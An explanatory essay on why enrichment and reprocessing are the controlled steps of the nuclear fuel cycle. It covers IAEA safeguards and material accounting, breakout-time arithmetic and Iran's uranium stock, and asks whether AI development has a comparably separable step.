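# Enrichment and Reprocessing as the Controlled Steps of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle, and Whether AI Has an Equivalent

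## Which parts of the nuclear fuel cycle lead to a bomb, and why ask the same of AI?

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of steps for turning uranium ore into reactor fuel, using the fuel to make electricity, and dealing with what remains. Only two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, can produce material for a nuclear weapon. They are known as the sensitive steps. Enrichment raises the share of one variety of uranium, and a plant that does this for reactor fuel can also do it for bombs. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, from used fuel. Since the 1970s, the countries that sell nuclear technology have mostly sold reactors and fuel and kept the sensitive steps to themselves. A similar arrangement would be attractive for AI if it has a comparable step.

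### Fission and isotopes

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that have the same chemistry but different numbers of neutrons, and so slightly different weights. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, a process called fission, and release energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons go on to split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. The Office of Technology Assessment, a former research arm of the US Congress, explained that uranium-238 can also split but releases too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. NTI's *Nuclear 101* explains that a reactor releases fission energy slowly and a bomb releases it all at once. Whether a lump of uranium can explode depends mostly on what share of it is uranium-235.

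### From the mine to the reactor

Miners dig uranium from pits and tunnels, or dissolve it underground and pump the solution up through wells. Processing plants then turn it into yellowcake, a uranium oxide powder. One fuel load for a typical large reactor may take nearly 800,000 pounds of yellowcake (about 360 tonnes), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a 2012 primer for US legislators. No quantity of yellowcake would make a bomb, because mining and chemical processing leave uranium's isotopes in their natural proportion.

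Conversion is also a chemical process. A conversion plant purifies the yellowcake and makes it into uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when heated. The uranium is still 0.7 percent uranium-235 and useless for a weapon.

Enrichment is the first step that changes the mix of isotopes. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 react almost identically, so the plant separates them by mass. A uranium hexafluoride molecule has a mass of 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238, a difference of less than 1 percent. In a gas centrifuge, a rotor spins the gas very fast inside a vacuum casing, which pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall and leaves a higher proportion of lighter ones near the centre. A single centrifuge separates very little, so operators link many of them in a cascade, with each stage passing gas slightly richer in uranium-235 to the next.

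In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a plant might take in 5.5 kilograms of natural uranium to produce 1 kilogram containing 3 percent uranium-235, and discard the remaining 4.5 kilograms as depleted uranium containing 0.2 percent. The plant concentrates existing uranium-235 rather than creating more, and about 30 of the 39 grams in the feed end up in the product.

Most reactors need fuel enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent uranium-235, according to *A guide*, by Claire Maden for the industry's news service. Uranium enriched above the natural level but below 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at 20 percent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). James Acton writes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that a practical warhead design calls for at least 80 percent. But an operator who can reach 5 percent can go higher by feeding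 the product through the same kind of machine again, so an enrichment plant worries other governments even when it has only ever made reactor fuel.

The 20 percent line is a convention, and specialists disagree about whether it is in the right place. Many new reactor designs call for fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, which the industry calls high-assay LEU. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons is below 20 percent, and called for a civilian ceiling of 10 or 12 percent. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found this unconvincing and objected that a lower ceiling would seriously harm useful reactor technology. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons was planning to commission an outside study of the risk, according to the International Panel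 on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). The dispute does not concern the fuel in today's ordinary power reactors, which is enriched to less than 5 percent.

Fuel fabrication comes next. The fabricator turns the enriched gas back into an oxide powder, presses and bakes it into pellets, and seals them in metal tubes 12 to 15 feet long. The finished fuel cannot make a bomb as it is, though it would give anyone with an enrichment plant a head start.

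### Spent fuel, and the choice it leaves

Fuel typically spends about three years in a reactor. Most of the heat comes from uranium-235 splitting, but uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons this releases. Over the following days, the nuclei that absorbed a neutron decay into plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction much as uranium-235 does. Any reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes some plutonium, whatever its owner intends.

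When operators remove fuel from a reactor, about 1 percent of it is plutonium. Another 96 percent is uranium and 3 percent is waste, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A bomb-maker can't use the plutonium in this state because it is spread in small amounts throughout the pellets, among waste so radioactive that people can work with the fuel only behind heavy shielding.

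The owner of spent fuel can leave the plutonium in it and store the fuel until the country has a deep repository to bury it in. The alternative is reprocessing, in which a large chemical plant dissolves the fuel and separates the uranium and plutonium from the waste. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, ordinary chemistry can separate them without the laborious sorting by weight that enrichment requires. Fuel makers can then blend the plutonium with uranium and send it back to a reactor. Supporters of reprocessing say it shrinks the waste and gets far more energy out of the world's uranium.

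Reprocessing also produces plutonium, a direct-use material, which means it can go into a bomb without further enrichment or transmutation. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is the other main kind. Experts have long argued about how well plutonium from modern power reactors would work in a weapon, because its mix of isotopes differs from that of plutonium made for weapons. Acton notes that the IAEA treats almost all plutonium as usable. In 2012 each of the two French plants at La Hague could reprocess up to 850 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If 1 percent of that fuel is plutonium, each plant could separate up to 8.5 tonnes a year, enough for roughly a thousand bombs at the eight kilograms apiece that the IAEA uses for planning.

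### Why a country can do without either step

A country can generate nuclear electricity without making its own fuel. More than 400 reactors operate in 31 countries (Isachenkov, 2026, *More countries are turning to nuclear power*, Associated Press). In the mid-2010s, Acton counted nine states running both enrichment and reprocessing plants, five running only enrichment plants and one running only a reprocessing plant. Even if all fifteen also had power reactors, about half of the reactor countries would have had neither kind of plant.

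These countries buy what they lack. In Maden's example, a South African reactor might burn uranium that came from an Australian mine and passed through a Canadian conversion plant, a British enrichment plant and a Swedish fuel factory. Buying usually makes commercial sense too. The Congressional Research Service judged that an enrichment plant serving only a few reactors would probably not be profitable, because one large plant could supply up to a quarter of the world market. Some reactors, such as the Canadian-designed Candu, run on natural uranium and need no enrichment. Most nuclear countries also skip reprocessing, which is even easier to do without.

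Iran has both a power reactor and a stock of more highly enriched uranium that the reactor has no use for. The reactor, at Bushehr, runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and IAEA inspectors visited it in September 2026. The stock is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, and inspectors have been unable to check it since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

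A country without its own enrichment plant depends on foreign sellers for reactor fuel. Even the United States cannot enrich enough uranium for its own reactors. In 2024 it banned imports of Russian low-enriched uranium until the end of 2040, and Russia responded with its own restrictions. After seeing this, a smaller country could reasonably want its own enrichment plant. Bought fuel also leaves plutonium in the buyer's storage pools, so buying fuel is safe only as long as the buyer has no reprocessing plant or the seller takes the spent fuel back.

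### The treaty and the inspectors

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 provides the legal framework for these controls. It defines nuclear-weapon states as countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires these parties to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. Article III also bars every party from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under inspection.

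In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. A country that wants centrifuges can therefore argue that the right to nuclear energy in Article IV covers them, provided that inspectors may visit. A supplier can answer that this right does not oblige anyone to sell a particular machine, and the supplier states later wrote export rules along those lines. The disagreement is more serious because Article X lets a party leave the treaty on three months' notice. A country that left with a reactor and some imported fuel would still be a long way from a bomb, but one that also had a working enrichment plant would be much closer.

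The IAEA is older than the treaty. Its 1956 Statute gives it two jobs that are in tension. It must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. The drafters had already noticed one of the sensitive steps, reprocessing. For projects under the agency's supervision, they gave it the power to approve how a country chemically processes irradiated material, but no matching power over enrichment. They also let it require the country to deposit any surplus fissile material with the agency, to prevent stockpiling.

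The two jobs also compete for money. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that the agency's "hyperfocus on safeguards" takes most of its regular budget and leaves technical help dependent on extra contributions. Iran has an obvious interest in weaker inspections, but promotion does come first in the Statute. Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who passes them to the Board of Governors, which must report any violation it finds to the UN Security Council. The agency has now used that route against Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

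The inspections and the accounting behind them are called IAEA safeguards. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, they aim to detect in good time the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly enough for a first bomb, and to deter diversion through the risk of early discovery. Inspectors compare a country's declared stocks with what they find. They cannot physically stop anyone from using the material, so safeguards are often compared to a burglar alarm, as Acton notes.

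Checking declared stocks does little to detect a plant that a country never declared. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice. They also gain access to check that a country has no undeclared material or to clear up inconsistencies in its reports. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) calls this "complementary" access.

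The Additional Protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Even with a protocol in force, the agency may not quickly conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to a 2026 statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had the protocol in force.

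### The same question about AI

An AI model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help someone design a poison, and a model that finds flaws in software can be used to repair them or to break in. Anyone who wants to spread the benefits of such models widely would like to do as the nuclear suppliers did and share nearly everything except what the dangerous use depends on.

Asking whether that is possible requires some vocabulary. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model does what its developers want. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, usually on specialised chips. Model weights are the numbers that training sets, and whoever holds them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data than the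 original training. Model safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help, and they are unrelated to IAEA safeguards.

A step is separable, as the term is used here, if the dangerous use needs it and people who want only the benefits can do without it. Enrichment is separable for a country that can buy fuel, and reprocessing is separable for a country that can store its waste. In AI, the things a supplier might hold back include the capacity for very large training runs, the weights, the most dangerous training data and the ability to fine-tune. A company can also keep the whole model on its own computers and sell only access to it. Each of these has to meet both conditions, and it is easy to find candidates that meet only one. An inspector can measure whether a uranium sample is enriched to 4.5 percent or 90 percent, but it is much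 less obvious what an inspector would measure in a model.

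## How much material makes a bomb, and how do inspectors count it?

The IAEA plans its inspections around a unit called the significant quantity. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in LEU, which is about 1.7 tonnes of uranium at 4.5 percent enrichment. The LEU figure is higher partly because further enrichment would leave some of the uranium-235 in the waste.

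A significant quantity differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA's figures allow for material a bomb-maker would lose while converting it to metal and shaping it.

### How long inspectors have

The IAEA also sorts material by how much processing it still needs before it can be used in a bomb. Plutonium and HEU are direct-use materials, while LEU, natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium are indirect-use materials because they would first have to go through an enrichment plant or a reactor.

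The plutonium in spent fuel already exists, so the IAEA classes it as direct-use material, but a bomb-maker would still have to extract it from intensely radioactive waste. The agency therefore divides direct-use material into irradiated and unirradiated kinds. At 1 percent plutonium, 800 kilograms of spent fuel contain a significant quantity.

The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of nuclear material into finished metal parts for a weapon, which it calls the conversion time. It uses these estimates to set its goals for how quickly to detect a diversion, traditionally within one month for unirradiated direct-use material, three months for irradiated direct-use material and one year for indirect-use material.

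| Starting material | Estimated conversion time | Traditional detection deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium or HEU compounds, and fresh fuel containing plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| LEU, natural or depleted uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built all the plants it needs, practised on harmless substitute metals, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the device.

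Even so, the deadlines are loose for the most dangerous material. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could turn it into bomb parts in ten days. Inspectors who met their one-month goal could still arrive almost three weeks too late. The experts who proposed the detection goals offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA can also inspect some sites less intensively once it concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

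### Counting things and measuring liquids

At most reactors, inspectors can count the fuel because it arrives in large numbered assemblies and leaves in the same assemblies. They check that the right number are present and that nobody has swapped one for a dummy. They also have to watch for borrowing, in which a state brings in material from another site to fill a gap during an inspection.

A reprocessing plant is much harder to check. Once workers have dissolved the fuel, the plutonium is in a liquid, and later a powder, moving through tanks and pipes. Inspectors have to measure volumes and concentrations and work out how much plutonium should be there. For each accounting period they calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

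MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Plutonium doesn't vanish in a chemical plant, so with perfect measurements a positive MUF would mean that material had gone missing. But all real measurements have errors, and some plutonium stays behind in pipes and filters, where operators have to estimate it using models less accurate than ordinary measurements. As Acton puts it, inspectors can offer only statistical confidence that a state has diverted nothing.

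Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If the fuel is 1 percent plutonium, that would yield 8 tonnes of plutonium, although *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) reports that Japan's electric utilities expect 6.6 tonnes. Planners customarily assume a measurement error of 1 percent at such a plant. That is 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, or ten significant quantities, if the yield is 8 tonnes, and 66 kilograms, or about eight, if it is 6.6 tonnes.

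The amount that could go missing without a reliable alarm is larger still. Suppose the 1 percent is one standard deviation, a measure of how far results scatter around the true value. If inspectors want no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they can raise an alarm only when the MUF exceeds about 1.65 standard deviations. The true loss must then be about 3.3 standard deviations to have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm. Using the utilities' figure, that is 218 kilograms of plutonium, or 27 significant quantities. A smaller loss might also set off the alarm, but the chance would be below 95 percent.

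Taking inventory more often helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. In one month the plant would handle about 550 kilograms of plutonium, so a 1 percent measurement error would be 5.5 kilograms. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect falls to about 18 kilograms, still more than two significant quantities. But an operator could instead take a little each month, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. If the measurement errors were random, they would partly cancel out and total only 19 kilograms over twelve months. But a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, so the yearly total approaches 66 kilograms.

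In 2003 Japanese officials said that the Tokai reprocessing plant, a much smaller facility, had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium over about 25 years than they had calculated. After a long investigation, they attributed most of the gap to plutonium lost in waste and to radioactive decay, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Nobody showed that any had been stolen, but 59 kilograms is more than seven significant quantities.

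### Cameras and seals

Because accounting alone can't establish whether material is missing, inspectors also rely on containment and surveillance. Containment means the walls, tanks and containers that hold the material, along with seals that reveal whether anyone has opened them. Surveillance mostly means cameras, and inspectors add radiation detectors at the points where plutonium could leave. If the plant has only a few exits and the instruments there record nothing unusual, an uncertain balance is less worrying.

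At Rokkasho, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities installed monitoring equipment throughout the plant and set up a shared laboratory on site, so that inspectors can analyse samples without sending them abroad. Inspectors also check the plant for pipes that the design drawings don't show.

Cameras and seals provide a different kind of evidence from accounting. A camera can show somebody moving a flask but can't weigh the plutonium inside it. Cameras and seals also fail, sometimes without any tampering, and inspectors then have to measure the material again. At a large reprocessing plant, the new measurement is also subject to the 1 percent error. There is no generally accepted way to express the protection from cameras and seals as a probability that could go into the same calculation as the MUF, so supporters and critics of these plants can disagree about how much protection the same equipment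 provides.

None of this has yet been tested in commercial operation at Rokkasho. Construction began in 1993 and was originally due to finish in 1997. In August 2024 the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, announced the 27th delay, partly because the regulator was still reviewing the plant's earthquake design, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The plant is now due to be completed by the end of March 2027, but another delay looks likely. In May the governor of the surrounding prefecture said the plant would "definitely be delayed", while the national government stood by the date, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). By July a government energy official was telling the governor that completion might be delayed, according to Saitama Shimbun's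 *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026). In September the operator was still preparing an amended application for design approval, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026).

The plant would also start well below full capacity. The operator plans to separate 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of the 2027 financial year and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). One percent of 3.2 tonnes is 32 kilograms, or four significant quantities.

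### Are the quantities too high?

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that the IAEA's figures are several times too high. They said the agency relied on outdated assumptions about how much material a weapon needs, and that even a country building its first weapon could manage with much less. If they are right, a state could divert enough for a bomb while inspectors correctly reported that no significant quantity was missing.

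Defenders of the present figures reply that the unit is meant for planning and assumes a country is making its first weapon. Such a country would probably choose a cautious design and waste some material. A country with long experience could use less, but Acton notes that the IAEA's detection efforts do not focus on such countries. The figures also came from an advisory group of experts from member states, and those states would have to pay for the extra inspections that lower figures would require.

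These are reasonable arguments for a budget, but they do not answer the technical criticism. A figure meant to mark the amount of material at which a bomb cannot be ruled out should be low enough to cover a bomb made by a competent beginner. Acton reports that the critics have such a beginner in mind.

Lowering the significant quantity would make less difference at Rokkasho than at laboratories and research reactors that hold only a few kilograms of direct-use material. Halving the figure for plutonium would double the number of significant quantities that Rokkasho's measurement error could hide, from about eight to about sixteen, without making any instrument more accurate. At the smaller sites, inspectors can measure or count the material well, and a lower threshold would make them do it more often.

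### Is plutonium from power reactors usable?

The other long-running dispute is about the plutonium itself. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then heavier isotopes. To make plutonium for weapons, operators remove the fuel early, before much of this has happened. Power companies leave fuel in for years to get their money's worth, which produces what is called reactor-grade plutonium.

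Some people in the nuclear industry, especially in countries that reprocess, regard reactor-grade plutonium as a poor or even useless weapon material. Its plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. The material also gives off more heat and radiation than weapons-grade plutonium, which makes it harder to work with. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued that the agency should treat different grades of plutonium differently. Countries that wanted plutonium weapons generally built special reactors or ran existing ones in ways that produced better material, which gives this view some support.

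The US Department of Energy reached the opposite conclusion in 1997. It held that a state or group with only modest skill could make a weapon from reactor-grade plutonium, and that an advanced weapon state could make a reliable one. The United States has disclosed that in 1962 it successfully tested a device containing what it called reactor-grade plutonium. Sceptics point out that the government has never published the exact mix of isotopes, and that the plutonium came from Britain, whose reactors of the time discharged fuel much earlier than modern ones do. The test may therefore be weak evidence about plutonium from today's power reactors.

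The sceptics have a good point about the 1962 test, but the rest of their case mostly shows that reactor-grade plutonium is inconvenient. That would matter a great deal to a government choosing its ideal material, but less to one that was in a hurry and already had tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium in storage. Even a weakened nuclear explosion could be devastating. The IAEA exempts plutonium from the direct-use category only if at least 80 percent of it is plutonium-238, a hot isotope used to power spacecraft, and plutonium from ordinary spent fuel contains far less than that.

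### The spent fuel standard

If the mix of isotopes offers little protection, the radioactive waste around the plutonium in spent fuel is its main safeguard. In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences applied this reasoning to the large amounts of surplus plutonium from dismantled US and Russian warheads. *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* recommended making this plutonium about as hard to recover as the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel, a goal that became known as the spent fuel standard. The two main ways to meet it were to burn the plutonium as reactor fuel or to seal it in glass with highly radioactive waste.

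The protection works best against thieves. A spent fuel assembly weighs hundreds of kilograms, and even ten years after leaving the reactor it can give an unshielded person next to it a fatal dose within minutes. A thief would need a crane and a heavy shielded cask to move it, then a chemical plant with thick walls and remote-controlled tools to extract the plutonium. Separated plutonium oxide is a powder that workers can handle in sealed glove boxes, and a significant quantity would fit in the boot of a car.

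The standard offers much less protection against a government. A state that owns the fuel already has the cranes and casks to move it. If it also has a reprocessing plant, legal or hidden, the radiation is an ordinary engineering problem. The IAEA estimates that the gap between irradiated fuel and separated plutonium compounds is a few months at most.

The radiation also fades. After the first few years, much of it comes from caesium-137, which loses half its strength every 30 years, so about a tenth of that part remains after a century. As the radiation weakens, it protects the fuel less and the fuel needs more guarding, which is one reason many governments want to bury it. Reprocessing removes the protection immediately, and mixing the separated plutonium with uranium to make fresh fuel does not restore it. Until a reactor has irradiated the mixture, the IAEA still classes it as unirradiated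 direct-use material, which it estimates could be made into a finished metal part in one to three weeks.

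## How quickly could a civilian plant produce material for a bomb?

An enrichment plant just big enough to fuel one large power reactor could turn natural uranium into a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in about three weeks. If it started with uranium already enriched to 60 percent, it could produce the same quantity in less than a day. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. It depends on how much more enrichment the material needs and how much the state's machines can do in a year.

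### Measuring enrichment

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU) rather than by the weight of the product, because a kilogram at 90 percent uranium-235 takes far more work than a kilogram at 4 percent. The effort also depends on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the depleted uranium, called tails.

Suppose F kilograms of feed go into a plant, and P kilograms of product and W kilograms of tails come out. Both the total uranium and the uranium-235 have to balance:

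F = P + W

F·x(F) = P·x(P) + W·x(W)

Here each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. The separative work is then:

SWU = P·V(x(P)) + W·V(x(W)) − F·V(x(F))

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V, the value function, is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in.

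Physicists chose this function so that the same centrifuge does the same amount of measured work whatever mixture it receives. A single centrifuge changes the concentration by a small amount proportional to x(1 − x), so it shifts a half-and-half mixture much more than a nearly pure one. To compensate, the second derivative of V must equal 1/(x²(1 − x)²), and the formula above is the solution for which V and its slope are both zero at x = 1/2.

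MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that the energy and equipment needed for an enrichment job are proportional to its separative work. A state with twice as many identical centrifuges can therefore do the same job in half the time.

Take 1 kilogram of uranium at 90 percent, made from natural uranium (0.711 percent) with tails of 0.3 percent. The balance equations give the feed:

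F = (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kilograms

That leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the three terms are:

SWU = 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193

A significant quantity of HEU contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Making that much takes about 5,400 SWU and six tonnes of natural uranium.

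Operators can use less uranium by doing more enrichment work, or the reverse. With tails of 0.2 percent, the same kilogram needs only 176 kilograms of feed but 227 SWU. A power company might choose that when uranium is expensive, while a government in a hurry would use more uranium to save time.

Enriching one kilogram of uranium to 4 percent for reactor fuel takes only about 5.3 SWU, but a large reactor uses around 20 tonnes of this fuel a year. Producing that much takes about 105,000 SWU, enough work for some twenty significant quantities. A plant that supplied one such reactor would need 19 days to do the work for one significant quantity, and a commercial plant that supplied ten would need two days.

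These times are lower limits. A cascade built to enrich uranium to 4 percent can't reach 90 percent in a single pass, so the operator would have to reconnect the machines or feed the product back through in batches. Either option takes time and wastes some of the enrichment work. The basic problem remains that a bomb needs very little enrichment work by the standards of the electricity industry.

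### Most of the work comes first

Enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel takes more work than enriching reactor fuel to bomb material. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach the 4 percent used in reactor fuel, a plant has to remove roughly 825 atoms of uranium-238. Removing another 140 brings the remainder to 20 percent, another 23 brings it to 60 percent, and 4 more bring it to 90 percent. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in the discarded uranium, called tails, but the pattern is the same.

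The table shows the formula's results for one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 percent, again with 0.3 percent tails. The last column is for the plant that fuels one large reactor and leaves out the time needed to rearrange the plant.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Share of the work already done | Work remaining | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6.1 tonnes | none | 5,400 SWU | 19 days |
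| 4 percent | 670 kilograms | 66 percent | 1,800 SWU | 6 days |
| 20 percent | 126 kilograms | 90 percent | 510 SWU | under 2 days |
| 60 percent | 42 kilograms | 98 percent | 126 SWU | 10 hours |

A limit on centrifuges alone does little to lengthen breakout time if a state can build up a stock of enriched uranium. A state that starts with uranium enriched to 4 percent needs only a third as many centrifuges to produce material for a bomb in the same time as one that starts with natural uranium. A large stock is also not much use for breakout without centrifuges to enrich it further. An agreement meant to lengthen breakout time therefore has to restrict the number of centrifuges, the size of the stock and the level of enrichment.

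### Iran and the 2015 deal

Before its 2015 deal with the major powers, Iran had about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges running, each capable of up to 1 SWU a year. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, calculated that these machines would need six to seven months to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium. Iran also had a large stock of uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent, which cut the time to three months. The formula gives much the same answer, because making one bomb's worth of material from 3.5 percent uranium takes about 2,000 SWU. In October 2013, the US government estimated two to three months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

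The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, took effect in January 2016 and raised this to at least a year. For ten years, Iran could keep 6,104 first-generation centrifuges and use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). It could not use more advanced machines to build up enriched uranium, and it could not enrich above 3.67 percent. It could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level, a cap that was to last for 15 years.

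Those 300 kilograms of gas contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, a little over a quarter of the 3.67 percent enriched uranium needed for one bomb. Using the whole stock would save Iran about 950 SWU and leave about 4,400 SWU of work. The Washington Institute put the centrifuges' average output at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At that rate, 5,060 of them would finish in 10.5 to 14 months.

Critics attacked the deal because its limits were temporary. After studying Iran's confidential plan for the deal's later years, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. A year earlier, before seeing the plan, it had estimated six months. Supporters could answer that ten years of long breakout times was much better than none. The deal didn't last long enough for the expiry dates to matter.

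President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 inspectors found Iran exceeding the deal's limits. The Arms Control Association reported that by December 2020 Iran's breakout time (the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb) had fallen to three or four months. A State Department official put it at as little as one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

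Iran had shortened the time mainly by enriching to 60 percent and installing many more centrifuges. It had nearly 22,000 by June 2025. Even at only 1 SWU a year each, the rate of the first-generation machines, they could have done the remaining 126 SWU in about two days.

State Department officials said that even if Iran went back to the deal's limits, its breakout time would be less than a year, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. Iran could ship out or dilute its uranium, but its engineers would still know how to run those centrifuges.

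### A stock that inspectors cannot check

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stock is for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) puts the total at 9,874.9 kilograms. Most of it was at low levels, including 6,024.4 kilograms enriched to no more than 5 percent, but 184.1 kilograms was enriched to up to 20 percent and 440.9 kilograms to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the 60 percent material.

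At 42 kilograms per bomb, the 60 percent material is enough for ten bombs, the same figure that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has given. Iran could move faster by leaving the tails as high as 20 percent. Each bomb would then require 49 kilograms, so Iran could make only nine, but the work per bomb would fall by half, to about 62 SWU. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's strategy, points out that a crude device could use 60 percent uranium directly, so Iran might not need to enrich further at all.

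Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify any of this material since. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's Board passed a resolution about the country's stock. In early February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored the 20 and 60 percent uranium. It asked to visit and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped all its inspections in Iran.

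By June 2026 the IAEA could not give any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the stock. Since the February attacks, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power reactor.

The agency's newest report, from 13 November 2026, describes the same situation. Iran told the agency that talks about resuming inspections could not proceed while it was under threat of attack (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). The IAEA's guidelines call for checking this kind of material every month, and by then 17 months had passed. Six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at a Board meeting to let inspectors back into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

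The long gap would be hard to repair even if Iran opened every site tomorrow. Grossi told the Board in September that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" more than a year earlier, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran. Inspectors can no longer rely on their old seals and measurements, so they would have to find the containers, some of which could be under collapsed tunnels, and measure everything again. If they found 40 kilograms missing, they might not be able to tell whether the bombing had scattered the uranium or someone had taken it.

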